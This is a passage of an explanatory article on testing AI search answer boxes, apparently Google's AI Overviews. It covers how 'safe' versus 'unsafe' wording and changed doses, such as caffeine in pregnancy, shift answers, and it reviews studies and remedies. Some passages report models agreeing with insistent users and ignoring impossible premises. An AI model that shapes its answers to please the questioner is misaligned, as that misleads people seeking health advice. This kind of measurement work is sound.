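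Positive or negative wording affected whether a box appeared. Google showed an Overview for 86.6% of the negative versions, 86.0% of the neutral ones and 76.4% of the positive ones (p = 0.03). Featured snippets were almost twice as common for negative versions (48.4%) as for neutral ones (24.8%).

The evidence for Overviews is stronger than that p-value suggests, because the researchers did not pair versions of the same question in their test. The percentages correspond to Overviews for 120 positive versions and 136 negative ones. For 118 questions, all three versions returned an Overview. So at most two questions had one for the positive version but not the negative, and at least 16 had one for the negative but not the positive. The least uneven split these counts allow is 18 to 2. If polarity made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about four times in 10,000.

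One possible reason is that Google withholds an Overview more readily when a wrong "yes" would be reassuring, but we can't confirm this from the counts. The neutral versions are harder to interpret because changing "Is it safe for…" to "Can…" altered the wording as well as the tone.

The researchers then used the 118 complete sets to see whether the tone of an Overview followed the tone of the question. Two people coded each answer as positive if it mainly discussed benefits, negative if it mainly discussed harms, and neutral otherwise. They agreed well on a sample of 33 answers (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81). Across all 354 answers, there was no statistically significant association between the tone of the question and the tone of the answer (chi-squared test, χ² = 8.24, 4 degrees of freedom, p = 0.08).

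This is the best live evidence available, and it rules out the most alarming possibility, that every Overview copies the tone of its question, which would have produced a χ² of 708. The study also compared questions on the same topic, which Li and Sinnamon did not. Its result need not conflict with the reports from 2024, because official guidance exists for much of pregnancy and baby care, whereas the earlier studies included contested political subjects. The researchers say that Google may have found a way to prevent the bias, or that these topics may produce more agreement.

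But polarity may still have had an effect. A p-value of 0.08 means that a result at least this uneven would occur in about one study in twelve if polarity made no difference. A small effect could easily have gone undetected, especially because the test treated the 354 answers as unrelated.

An invented example shows how much matching can matter. Suppose 60 of the 118 questions get a positive answer when asked positively and 48 do when asked negatively. A test that ignores the matching gives p = 0.12. If 12 answers changed from positive to negative and the rest stayed the same, a matched test gives p = 0.0005.

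Coding the tone also misses some errors and exaggerates others. "Safe if you heat it first" and "unsafe unless you heat it first" give the same advice in opposite tones. If one answer said a food was safe and another said it was unsafe, but both spent most of their length on risks, both would count as negative. The study's codebook for contradictions would have worked better for these cases, but the researchers did not use it to compare the "safe" and "unsafe" Overviews.

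In one example the researchers published, the Overview for a question about whether lunch meat was safe during pregnancy stated that it was generally considered safe and included a recommendation to heat it. In another, the question was whether feta was unsafe, and the answer was that it could be. Both answers agreed with their questions, but to tell whether the wording was responsible, we would also need the answers to "Is lunch meat unsafe?" and "Is feta safe?"

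The tone analysis also left out 39 of the 157 questions, nearly always because the positive version had returned no Overview. These are the questions where polarity most visibly affected what a reader saw. Each version was searched only once, so for any one question the study can't separate an effect of polarity from chance. The results describe the model Google was using in April 2025.

### Laboratory tests with fixed medical evidence

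In a live search, the words "safe" and "unsafe" may lead the system to different pages. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, ruled this out by giving the models the same evidence for both wordings. The evidence came from 368 Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of medical trials. For each review, they supplied summaries of its trials, about five on average. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, with matched questions such as "How effective is meditation therapy for anxiety disorders?" and "How ineffective is meditation therapy for anxiety disorders?"

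Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each answer by the treatment's stated effect on an outcome: higher, lower, no different or uncertain. As a baseline, the researchers asked the positive question twice and compared those answers.

| Questions | Agreement, positive asked twice | Agreement, positive and negative |
|---|---|---|
| All questions in technical language | 76.2% | 72.0% |
| Single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% |
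| Conversations of four messages | 78.4% | 70.7% |
| Single questions in plain language | 75.5% | 71.9% |

Switching between positive and negative wording lowered agreement between answers by about 3 percentage points for single questions and 8 for conversations. Using plain language did not make the effect noticeably larger. Answers to the same question disagreed about a quarter of the time, so most of the disagreement between opposite versions was not due to the switch in wording. Some of it may come from the judging model, whose judgments the researchers did not systematically check against people's.

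The 4.2-point drop in the first row shows that wording mattered, because the two rates should have been about equal if it had no effect. But the drop doesn't measure the size of the effect well, because the baseline contains no repeats of the negative question. Suppose a model reports a benefit in 90% of answers to the positive question and 80% of answers to the negative one. Answers to opposite versions then disagree 26% of the time, and repeats of the positive question disagree 18% of the time, a gap of 8 points. Repeats of the negative question disagree 32% of the time, so averaging both kinds of repeat gives a baseline of 25% and a gap of only 1 point.

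The questions also mixed several kinds of change. Some pairs replaced a word with its opposite, as in "Is X safe?" and "Is X dangerous?" Others reported what a friend, a doctor or an AI had said, which gives the model different claims to respond to. The largest effect was between "How effective is X?" and "How ineffective is X?", the second of which implies that the treatment works poorly.

In the conversations, the user became steadily more insistent. One version of the third message was "This means I should get X, that's safe right?" The gap generally grew as the conversation continued, though not for every model. We would expect this if models tend to agree with people. However, someone who types one question into a search box puts much less pressure on the model.

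Yun and colleagues' results also support the warning that similarity scores can't detect changed verdicts. Average cosine similarity fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when they reversed the question, even though agreement about the evidence fell in every model.

### Naming the right or the wrong answer

A model that answers "yes" too often may be biased toward "yes" in general, or toward whatever answer is named in the question. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that can distinguish between these two biases. The benchmark gives a model a fixed description of a legal, financial or medical case. Some questions name the correct category for the case and others name a wrong one, and each yes-or-no question also has a negated form.

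In one case, a person who wants to sue a shop asks how to file the claim. The correct category is "courts", not "consumer".

| Question | Correct answer | Model that always says "yes" | Model that favours the category named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a courts question? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| This is not a courts question, correct? | No | Yes | No |
| Is this a consumer question? | No | Yes | Yes |
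| This is not a consumer question, correct? | Yes | Yes | No |

Both faulty models get half the questions right, but they fail on different ones. Kim and colleagues tested nine open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. Accuracy was usually higher when the correct answer was "yes", whichever category the question named, so the models tended to say "yes".

The models also favoured whichever category the question named. In multiple-choice questions, which avoid the preference for "yes", they were right 55% to 62% of the time with neutral wording, 70% to 90% when the question named the correct answer, and 48% to 62% when it named a wrong one. Naming a wrong answer reduced accuracy for seven of the nine models, while the other two were slightly more accurate than with neutral wording.

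Accuracy depended on where the suggestion appeared, especially for Mistral 7B. It was right 85.2% of the time when a neutral question came with a reason that pointed to a wrong answer, but only 27.5% when the question itself named the wrong answer. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 67.4% and 61.0%. So a tester should vary the question and any background information separately.

No model answered every yes-or-no question correctly for even one case. This is a strict test because each case had about 63 such questions. A model that was right 99% of the time, with unrelated errors, would get a perfect score on only 53% of cases. Average accuracy on single questions is more informative, and at 52% to 61% it was not much better than guessing.

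These models are all smaller or older than the ones in current search products, and Kim and colleagues allowed only very short answers. The study shows that wording can change an answer when the evidence stays the same, but its percentages don't reliably indicate how often rewording would change an AI Overview's answer.

### When models overlook "not"

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler skill. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". "What is not the capital of Spain?" has many correct answers, but Madrid isn't one of them.

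The researchers counted only cases in which the model had answered the original question correctly. The eight models changed their answer in only 28.9% to 62.6% of these cases and repeated it in the rest. Newer commercial models also had trouble, with GPT-5.6 Luna changing its answer 48.0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 60.3%. When models did change their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right type, such as another city.

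In the six open models, the more confident a model was in its original answer, such as Madrid for the capital of Spain, the more likely it was to repeat that answer after the researchers added "not".

To find out why, they measured and altered the internal workings of several open models. "Not" weakened the parts of the model that look up the usual answer and strengthened a default alternative, such as Paris for questions about capitals. But the model did not reliably use the information it had about the usual answer to exclude it. When support for Madrid was strong, the weakening was often not enough to keep the model from outputting Madrid.

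The researchers partly reversed these failures in Gemma 3 12B by doubling the changes that "not" had produced in selected parts of the network. The model then still repeated its original answer in 58.6% of the cases where it had done so before. This is good evidence that "not" had affected the model's processing, but too weakly to change its answer. The researchers also reduced the errors through training.

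However, hardly anyone would type "What is not the capital of Spain?" into a search engine, and a person who saw it might assume the "not" was a mistake. We therefore can't use the failure rates to estimate how often an answer box would misread "Is 150 mg of caffeine not safe?" They are an even poorer guide to "unsafe", a familiar word with its own meaning. Hasan and colleagues also got better results with "incorrect" than with "not correct", which suggests that "unsafe" should cause less trouble than "not safe", although much of that difference probably comes from the ambiguity of "not".

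### Retrieval, agreement or misreading

An answer could lean towards the question because the system finds pages that match the wording. Stafford, in *Confirmation bias in search*, points out that a search for "health benefits of coriander" favours pages that contain the words "health benefits". Presch's snippets are the clearest live example of such matching, because Google chose different passages from one article and no model rewrote them. The evidence for Overviews is thin. They cited much the same kinds of websites for positive, neutral and negative questions (p = 0.68), but this doesn't rule out matching, because a health website can have one page about risks and another about safe limits.

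Agreement with the questioner is a different explanation, because it can occur even when the system finds balanced pages. Interviews by Venkit and colleagues suggest that this happened in 2023 or 2024. Yun and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both kept the evidence fixed, so retrieval can't explain their effects. Neither study completely isolates agreement, because some of Yun and colleagues' questions contained new claims, and Kim and colleagues argue that their effects came from models reasoning from an assumption in the question, not from sycophancy. Readers can't tell which cause produced a wrong answer, but the cause matters for choosing a remedy.

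Yoon and colleagues come closest to testing poor handling of "not" on its own, because adding the word to a question about capitals doesn't give the model an opinion to agree with. No study has separated all three causes in a live answer box.

A tester can partly do this by asking about both 150 mg and 400 mg of caffeine, two questions with opposite correct answers. The table shows what a box would answer if it had only one fault.

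| Behaviour | 150 mg: safe? | 150 mg: unsafe? | 400 mg: safe? | 400 mg: unsafe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Agrees with the question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reads "unsafe" as "safe" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Always warns | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A tester who asks only about 150 mg can't tell whether the system is agreeing with the question or misreading "unsafe". Asking about 400 mg as well distinguishes the two. But four yeses could mean either that the system agrees with the question or that it found only pages matching the question's wording. To tell which, the tester has to compare answers that cite the same pages, or give a model fixed pages in the laboratory.

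A box that always warns answers consistently about each dose, but it is wrong about 150 mg. Hasan and colleagues suggest reporting accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", and using the lower figure as the summary. A box that always warns would score 50% on each, and one that always says "yes" would score 100% and 0%. Their measure therefore detects a fixed preference for "yes", but the tester needs separate results for each dose to detect excessive caution.

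Real search boxes will rarely match one row perfectly, so the tester should repeat each question and calculate how often the answers call the dose safe. Suppose 95% of answers to "Is 150 mg safe?" call it safe, but only 80% of answers to "Is 150 mg unsafe?" do. If the share for 400 mg also falls, say from 10% to 2%, the answers are shifting towards the question's wording at both doses, as expected from agreement or retrieval. If it rises from 10% to 25%, misreading "unsafe" is the better explanation.

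The full sentence can also show the cause of a wrong answer. If the reply to "Is 150 mg unsafe?" is "Yes, 150 mg is below the recommended limit", the model has the right fact but has probably answered as if the question said "safe". "Yes, 150 mg is unsafe because it raises the risk of miscarriage" is a different failure, and the tester should check whether any of the cited pages gave the 200 mg limit.

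## Testing the effect of changing a number in the question

Changing a number in a question can change the correct answer, whereas rewording the question or switching between positive and negative phrasing leaves the underlying fact the same. For example, an answer box should approve 50 mg of caffeine a day during pregnancy and reject 600 mg. If it approved both doses, it would be consistent, but its answer about 600 mg would be dangerous. The tester therefore has to check that the answer changes between the right two numbers and nowhere else, which can't be done by counting disagreements between answers.

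### Building a number series

The test needs a question that an official limit can settle, such as the caffeine question. The NHS's *Foods to avoid in pregnancy* gives a limit of 200 mg a day. The tester writes versions of the question that differ only in the amount, with some below the limit and some above it, such as 50, 150, 190, 210, 300 and 600 mg.

The series needs amounts both far from the limit and close to it. If the tester asked only about 50 and 600 mg, a box that used a 400 mg limit would look as good as one that used 200 mg. If the tester asked only about 190 and 210 mg and got the same verdict for both, the box might be ignoring the number or using a higher limit.

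Doses between 200 and 300 mg make poor questions on their own, but in a series they help to show whether the box is using the NHS limit or the 300 mg figure from the World Health Organization (WHO, 2025).

Each dose needs several runs, since chance alone can make a series look irrational. Suppose a box uses the right limit but gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time at every dose. A tester who asks about each of the six doses once will see a sensible pattern only if the verdicts never switch back from unsafe to safe. The probability of that is:

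0.9⁶ + 2 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9³ × 0.1³ = 0.66

In the other 34% of cases, the box will seem to approve a larger dose after rejecting a smaller one. A complete switch from approval to rejection takes fewer runs to confirm. If a box approves 190 mg five times out of five and rejects 210 mg five times out of five, the dose almost certainly affects the answer, because a split this complete would occur less than 1% of the time if it had no effect.

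### Three ways to fail

For each dose, the tester calculates the share of answers that call it safe. For the caffeine question, the share should be close to 100% up to 200 mg and close to zero above that. A box can depart from this pattern in three main ways.

The box may not respond to the threshold, so that the share hardly changes from 50 to 600 mg, for example when it warns about every dose or approves every dose. It may also switch at the wrong place, such as between 300 and 600 mg, or call a larger dose safe after calling a smaller one unsafe.

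Of the three faults, only a reversal produces contradictory answers, so a search box with either of the other two could have a contradiction rate of zero.

### Scoring the caffeine series

The following results are invented. They show, for three imaginary search boxes, how many of 20 answers called each dose safe, assuming every answer gave a clear verdict.

| Daily dose | Correct result (NHS limit) | Box A | Box B | Box C |
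|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mg | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 150 mg | 20 | 19 | 20 | 18 |
| 190 mg | 20 | 19 | 19 | 6 |
| 210 mg | 0 | 19 | 19 | 16 |
| 300 mg | 0 | 18 | 17 | 3 |
| 600 mg | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

To find where a box's answers switch from safe to unsafe, the tester tries every position for a single switch, including no switch, and picks the one that the fewest answers contradict.

| Score | Box A | Box B | Box C |
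|---|---|---|---|
| Correct below 200 mg | 97% | 98% | 73% |
| Correct above 200 mg | 8% | 40% | 68% |
| Correct overall | 53% | 69% | 71% |
| Best position for a switch | None | Between 300 and 600 mg | Between 210 and 300 mg |
| Answers that don't fit it | 7 of 120 | 5 of 120 | 23 of 120 |

Box A's answers don't change at the threshold, while Box B's change clearly but at the wrong amount. If the tester leaves out 210 and 300 mg, where official advice differs, Box B gets 79 of 80 answers right, so it may be using the WHO figure. That is a smaller fault than Box A's, but a woman who follows NHS advice would still get the wrong answer about 210 mg.

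Box C shows a reversal: it approves 210 mg far more often than 190 mg. If both doses had the same chance of approval, 190 mg would fall this far behind in about two of every thousand tests (one-sided Fisher's exact test). This pattern would be wrong whatever the official limit. Yet Box C has the best overall accuracy, and it also ranks first when each box is scored by the lower of its two accuracy figures. The report should therefore include the whole series, or at least where the answers switch and how many don't fit that pattern.

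Some answers will also state a limit without saying whether the number in the question is within it. For example, "Experts recommend no more than 200 mg" is a true reply to a question about 210 mg, but the reader has to compare the two numbers. These answers need their own category, because counting them as correct would hide whether the search box can make the comparison.

### Changing the unit or the number format

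Writing 190 mg as "0.19 g" or "one hundred and ninety milligrams" doesn't change the amount, so the verdict should stay the same. These versions belong in a separate test. That test should include amounts above and below the limit, because otherwise a search box that approves every amount would pass.

Cups are a poor unit for this test, even though people think in them, because sources disagree about how much caffeine they contain. The NHS estimates 75 mg for a cup of tea, so three cups contain 225 mg, which is over the 200 mg limit. *Is caffeine good or bad for pregnancy and breastfeeding?*, from the European food information organisation EUFIC, equates 200 mg with about three and a half cups. Ireland's health service, the HSE, says two to four. A question about three cups of tea therefore has no agreed answer. Cans of cola work better because the NHS and EUFIC both give about 40 mg a can.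 Four cans contain about 160 mg, which is under the limit, and eight contain about 320 mg, which is over it.

Models can get unit comparisons wrong even when no limit has to be looked up. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven small open models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" They measured closeness as the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two quantities, which is −0.04 in this example. Accuracy was high for large differences and fell sharply as this value approached zero. It also tended to be lower when a question mixed metric and imperial units.

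The researchers then tried to predict which quantity a model would prefer. For one model comparing metric lengths, the true difference in size explained only 2% of the variation in close cases. Two simple clues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, together explained 76%. The model seemed to weigh these clues against each other instead of converting both lengths to the same unit.

The close cases in that analysis had a logarithm between −0.2 and 0.2. For a limit of 200 mg, that means doses of about 126 to 317 mg, which includes every dose in the caffeine series except 50 and 600 mg. The clues conflict only when the units differ, as when a box compares "0.21 g" with a limit of "200 mg". A box that rejects 210 mg but approves 0.21 g has probably made this kind of mistake. The models in Google Search are much larger than these, so they may well make it less often.

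### Laboratory tests on altered claims

The most relevant laboratory studies come from fact-checking. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) gave models real claims containing numbers, along with evidence from fact-checking sources, and asked whether each claim was true. They then changed the numbers and asked again.

In one pair of tests, the researchers took 213 true claims and wrote the numbers out in words. One version kept the original value, and the other raised it by 10%, which made the claim false. Some of the paper's illustrations show larger changes, so some of the altered numbers may have differed by more than 10%. The table shows how often several models judged each version true when given instructions but no examples.

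| Model | Original value in words | Altered value in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 31% |
| Qwen3 32B | 86% | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 83% | 44% |

Every model responded to the change, but some much less than others. GPT-4o mini was the best at recognising the true claims, so it would have ranked first in a test that used only those. But it did well partly because it accepted claims so readily, including 43% of the false ones.

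The format of a number also affected the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 83% of the original true claims, but only 44% after the researchers replaced an exact figure with a range around it, such as "between 20 and 30 percent" for 25%. A tester could check for this by adding "between 140 and 160 mg" to the caffeine series, since the whole range is below the limit.

Replacing digits with # signs and putting a minus sign in front of a percentage reduced accuracy the most in the study. Hardly anyone would type either into a search engine, so these results are the least relevant to AI search boxes.

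### Near misses and the effect of training

In a follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (October 2026), Aarnes and Setty tried to correct these errors by training models on an equal mix of original and altered claims. The table shows the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after training, grouped by how far the altered number was from the original.

| Size of the change | Before training | After training | Gain (percentage points) |
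|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 88.0% | 95.5% | 7.5 |
| 10–25% | 90.1% | 98.6% | 8.4 |
| 25–50% | 94.1% | 99.4% | 5.3 |
| 50–100% | 94.1% | 98.8% | 4.8 |
| Over 100% | 96.7% | 99.6% | 2.9 |

Near misses were the hardest, and training raised accuracy most for changes of up to 25%. The researchers take this as evidence that the model had learned to compare quantities and not just to spot signs of editing, which should be easiest when the change is large. But near misses also left more room for improvement. Training removed the smallest proportion of errors for the closest numbers, about 62% for changes of up to 10%, compared with about 88% for changes of more than 100%.

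These accuracy figures also overstate how well the untrained model noticed altered numbers, because many of the claims were false before anyone altered them. When an alteration had turned a true claim into a false one, the untrained model was right only 63% of the time, and the trained model 98%. GPT-5.4 Pro, which had no such training, scored 74% on the same test. All three scores include hidden and negative numbers. Without those, GPT-5.4 Pro scores about 90% and the trained model about 97%.

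The study's most useful result for answer boxes comes from a test that kept the claim the same and changed the evidence. The researchers used 5,227 pairs of Wikipedia sentences, each pair showing a sentence before and after someone revised a number in it. One version supported the claim and the other refuted it. A model got credit only if it judged the claim correctly against both versions.

| Training | Both judgements correct |
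|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| Altered claims | 54.5% |
| Revised evidence | 96.6% |
| Both kinds | 97.2% |

Training on altered claims made the model much worse at judging claims that something is above or below a limit. It had apparently learned to check whether two numbers were about equal. For instance, it accepted evidence of $24.9 million as support for "more than $25 million". An instruction that explained the mistake recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Training on both kinds of claim fixed the problem without lowering accuracy on altered claims.

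An answer box that handled 210 mg the same way would treat it as close enough to 200 mg. A tester should therefore include doses just above and just below the limit, because a model that checks for approximate equality would get 190 mg right by accident.

### Harder questions and impossible ones

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) offers a way to describe how performance declines as questions get harder. It used 100 school mathematics problems and 4,473 altered versions. Most alterations, such as added typing errors, irrelevant sentences or conflicting instructions, kept every quantity and the correct answer the same, so the results don't show how models respond to a changed number.

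Golsefid graded the alterations on five levels and defined a model's collapse point as the lowest level at which its accuracy fell below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems. We can adapt this to the caffeine series by treating 50 and 600 mg as the easy level, 150 and 300 mg as the middle level, and 190 and 210 mg as the hard level. Box C is right 100% of the time at the easy level, 88% at the middle level and 25% at the hard level, so it collapses at the hard level. Box B collapses at the middle level.

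Box A never collapses, because it answers only 55% of the easy questions correctly and does barely worse on the harder ones. A collapse point is therefore misleading unless the report also gives the accuracy on the easy questions.

One group of alterations in the study did change the correct answer, because it made the problems unanswerable. The four models flagged missing essential information 92% to 95% of the time. When a problem rested on an impossible premise, three of them flagged it only 7% or 8% of the time and usually calculated an answer anyway. The smallest model, phi4-mini, flagged it 47% of the time.

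A wrong limit in a search question is a milder version of this problem. The British consumer organisation Which? asked ChatGPT and Copilot how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", and neither pointed out that the allowance for these tax-free accounts is £20,000. A tester can similarly ask "How should I spread my 300 mg caffeine allowance over the day during pregnancy?" and record whether the answer corrects the figure.

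### From checking claims to answering searches

Checking a claim is like answering a search in that the model has to compare a number from the user with a number in a text. But in fact-checking studies the model receives the right evidence, whereas an answer box has to find it and may retrieve several pages with different limits. Most of the claims are also about whether a quantity has a particular value, while the caffeine question is about whether a dose falls below a limit. The Wikipedia test is closer to the caffeine question in this way, although its evidence was a single sentence.

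Another difference is that the models in these studies had to choose true or false, while an AI Overview can state the limit and add a warning, which may help the reader even if the verdict is unclear. We can use the laboratory results to decide which numbers to test, but not to estimate how often a search product would get them wrong.

No published research appears to have tested a live AI answer box by changing the number in a question step by step until it crossed an official limit, though a company or news outlet may have done so. The closest live audits tested other things. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* counted numerical mismatches between the two boxes when both answered the same question. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations with marking schemes written by doctors, but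 it was not designed to test a series of doses. It is therefore unknown how often AI Overviews ignore a threshold, misplace it or reverse their verdict.

### Finding the cause of a wrong verdict

The limit in an answer is often the best clue to what went wrong. The table gives four possible replies to a question about 210 mg a day during pregnancy.

| Reply | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Safe, because the limit is 300 mg | The box used a page with a different limit |
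| Safe, because adults can have up to 400 mg | The box used a limit for another group |
| Safe, because the limit is 200 mg | The model had the right limit but did not compare the numbers correctly |
| Safe when written as 0.21 g, unsafe as 210 mg | The model confused the units |

If the answers don't state a limit, testing more doses can help show which one the box is using. Box B's answer changes somewhere between 300 and 600 mg, which would fit either the WHO figure or the 400 mg limit for healthy adults. Asking about 350 mg would distinguish them, because only the 400 mg limit would allow it. The tester can also repeat the series without "during pregnancy". The answer should then change at a higher dose, and if it doesn't, the box is probably not taking pregnancy into account.

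For some questions, the limit depends on details the user left out. The right dose of an over-the-counter medicine, the subject of *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026), often depends on age. A search box that gives a different answer when the question says "for a six-year-old" may be working correctly, so the tester has to specify such details and keep them the same when changing the number.

A page can also give an outdated limit. Which?'s *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?* reports that ChatGPT gave the limit of Britain's deposit protection scheme as £85,000, months after it had risen to £120,000 on 1 December 2025. ChatGPT is a chatbot rather than a search box, but a series of questions with different amounts could detect the same error in either. If a search box answers that £80,000 in one bank is fully protected but £100,000 is not, it has probably used the old limit. Testing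 with legal limits like this one also avoids the problem of health authorities disagreeing with each other.

The number in the question may affect retrieval. A search for "300 mg" could favour pages that contain that figure, including those about the WHO recommendation, while few pages mention 210 mg. A box might then reject 210 mg and approve 300 mg. Nobody has shown that this happens in AI Overviews. A tester who sees such a reversal can add 290 mg to the series. If the box rejects 290 mg and approves 300 mg, a plausible explanation is that the search favoured pages containing "300 mg".

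Better retrieval is unlikely to help when an answer states the right limit but gets the verdict wrong. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports a loosely similar problem in a laboratory test of open models. Each model was given the probability that its answer was correct and the minimum probability for giving that answer, so it only had to compare the two. When the researchers raised the minimum by 0.40, the probability at which the OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 models began to answer rose by only 0.07 to 0.31, and for the Tulu 3 models it fell.

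The models responded more strongly when the prompt left out the question and their own answer. Some also gave weight to their own confidence, so a failure to compare the numbers may not be the only cause. A tester can isolate that failure in the caffeine test by giving a model one page that states the 200 mg limit and asking about 190 and 210 mg. If the model approves both amounts, retrieval can't be the cause of the error.

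## Making answers more consistent and checking that it worked

A search company can try to remove inconsistency at any step between receiving a question and showing the answer. Each remedy takes more computing time, reduces accuracy or leaves more questions unanswered. Testers have seen Google Search withhold answers, but outsiders can't see which other remedies AI Overviews use, so most of the evidence comes from laboratory systems.

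### Mapping different wordings to one question

Before searching for pages, a system could convert "I'm expecting a baby. Can I have 150 mg of caffeine a day?" into "Is 150 mg of caffeine a day safe during pregnancy?" and answer that instead. If it also stores the answer, everyone who asks gets the same one until the stored copy expires. Engineers call this semantic caching and use it mainly to save time and money.

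Reusing cached answers risks treating two different questions as one. Caches often match questions by how similar their embeddings are, and changing a number barely affects that similarity. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested this with shopping instructions in which only the item and the price varied. A cache that matched by similarity was wrong every time it reused an answer. The researchers' method stored a small program with slots for the item and price. It handled over 97% of the instructions, with an error rate of about 2%. When the verbs varied too, it handled only 84% and made more errors.

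Extra checks can make reusing answers much safer. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) describes a system for questions about company data that reuses an answer only if several separate tests of equivalence all agree. Of 200 test questions, 54 had an equivalent in the cache, and the system recognised 47 of them. The seven it missed were rewordings that had failed its similarity filter. It correctly rejected the 146 questions with no equivalent, although all of them had passed that filter. Similarity alone would therefore have got all 153 of these cases wrong. Reusing an answer took about 0.4 seconds, compared with 3.4 for producing a new one.

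Ambiguous questions are harder, because the system has to guess what the person meant. *Semantic Caching for OLAP via LLM-Based Query Canonicalization (Extended Version)* (2026) converted database questions into a fixed form. Of 63 deliberately difficult questions, it converted 28 correctly and 30 wrongly, and produced an invalid result for five. Filtering out doubtful conversions cut the wrong ones to nine but rejected 54% of the questions, including about eight it had converted correctly. A search engine with such a filter would have to answer the rejected questions without converting them, and their wordings are probably the most likely to cause inconsistency.

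### Retrieving pages for both "safe" and "unsafe"

A system could search for both the positive and the negative form of a question, whichever one the user typed, and give the model the pages from both searches. This requires at least one more search and more text for the model to read.

The best evidence for sharing pages comes from paraphrases rather than opposite questions. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* measured how often a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave consistent answers to five paraphrases of a question, as judged by another model. The table shows the results for Natural Questions, grouped by how much the documents retrieved for different paraphrases overlapped.

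| Overlap of documents (Jaccard) | Agreement, each paraphrase with its own documents | Agreement, same documents for all |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 41.5% | 67.0% |
| 0.2–0.5 | 54.0% | 68.4% |
| Above 0.5 | 64.9% | 69.2% |

Sharing documents helped most where the searches had found different ones, but about a third of the pairs still disagreed. It also didn't improve accuracy on the paraphrases, which was 58.8% with separate documents and 57.9% with shared ones.

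Opposite questions may benefit less from combining the pages, since Yun and colleagues found that positive and negative wording changed answers even when the evidence was the same. Doing this could also make both answers worse. If a search for "unsafe" brings back alarming but unreliable pages, the person who asked whether 150 mg was safe will get an answer based on them too.

### Training a model to answer paraphrases alike

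The same researchers trained the model that writes the answer, with a method they call Con-RAG. For each question, the model wrote four answers to each of six paraphrases. The more words an answer shared with a sample of answers to the other paraphrases, the higher its reward. If the question had a short known answer, correct answers also received a reward. Training then made highly rewarded answers more likely.

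| Question collection | Agreement before | Agreement after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8% | 91.3% | 56% | 77% |
| HotpotQA | 62.5% | 73.6% | 37% | 45% |
| 2Wiki | 65.5% | 77.8% | 28% | 39% |
| MuSiQue | 48.2% | 72.3% | 8% | 23% |
| ELI5 | 62.8% | 72.7% | 74% | 78% |
| Natural Questions | 53.2% | 59.3% | 61% | 59% |

The first four collections need short answers, which count as accurate only if they exactly match the correct one. The last two need longer answers, which a model graded. For these two, the training rewarded only agreement, yet accuracy rose on ELI5 and fell only slightly on Natural Questions. The researchers suggest that correct answers recur across paraphrases more often than invented ones, so rewarding agreement favours them.

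Training on correct answers alone improved consistency less than rewarding agreement did. In a test on TriviaQA with a smaller model, it raised agreement from 73% to 75%, while rewarding agreement alone raised it to 79% and rewarding both raised it to 82%.

This is good evidence that training can reduce the effect of rewording, but it doesn't show that the method would work for "safe" and "unsafe". The reward counts shared words, so adding "not" barely changes it. The paraphrases also all had the same correct answer, so the training didn't teach the model when an answer should change. Narrow training can also backfire. Aarnes and Setty found that training a model on altered numbers made it worse at judging whether a quantity was above a limit.

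### Training a model to notice "not"

Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, created training material by adding or removing negation in text from Wikipedia. In one exercise, the model had to recognise that "It didn't display any images" could follow "The computer screen stayed blank", but "It displayed some images" could not. In another, it had to predict whether the next sentence would contain a negation.

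This raised accuracy on CondaQA, a collection of 14,182 questions about passages containing negation, by 1.8 to 9.1 percentage points. A stricter score counts a question only if the model answers it correctly for the original passage and all three edited versions. The exercise with reversed sentences raised this score from 3.6% to 11.1% for BERT-large but hardly changed it for the smaller BERT-base. BERT and RoBERTa, the models in the study, are far smaller and older than those in search products. A larger question-answering model had already reached 42.2% on the stricter score without these exercises, so size and other training evidently matter a lot.

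In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues reported a method for newer models. They measured how adding "not" changed the scores a model gave to possible answers. They then exaggerated that change until another answer scored higher than the original by a set margin, which was wider when the model had been more confident. They trained the model to reproduce the exaggerated scores, with a penalty for changing its answers to ordinary questions.

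Before training, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 58.1% of cases when the researchers added "not" to questions like those used in the training. After training, it did so in 96.6%. On five other collections of questions, the rate rose from 46.9% to 85.0%. The model's average score on general tests fell only slightly, from 78.0% to 77.7%. However, the negated questions were artificial, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?"

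### Checking a draft against related answers

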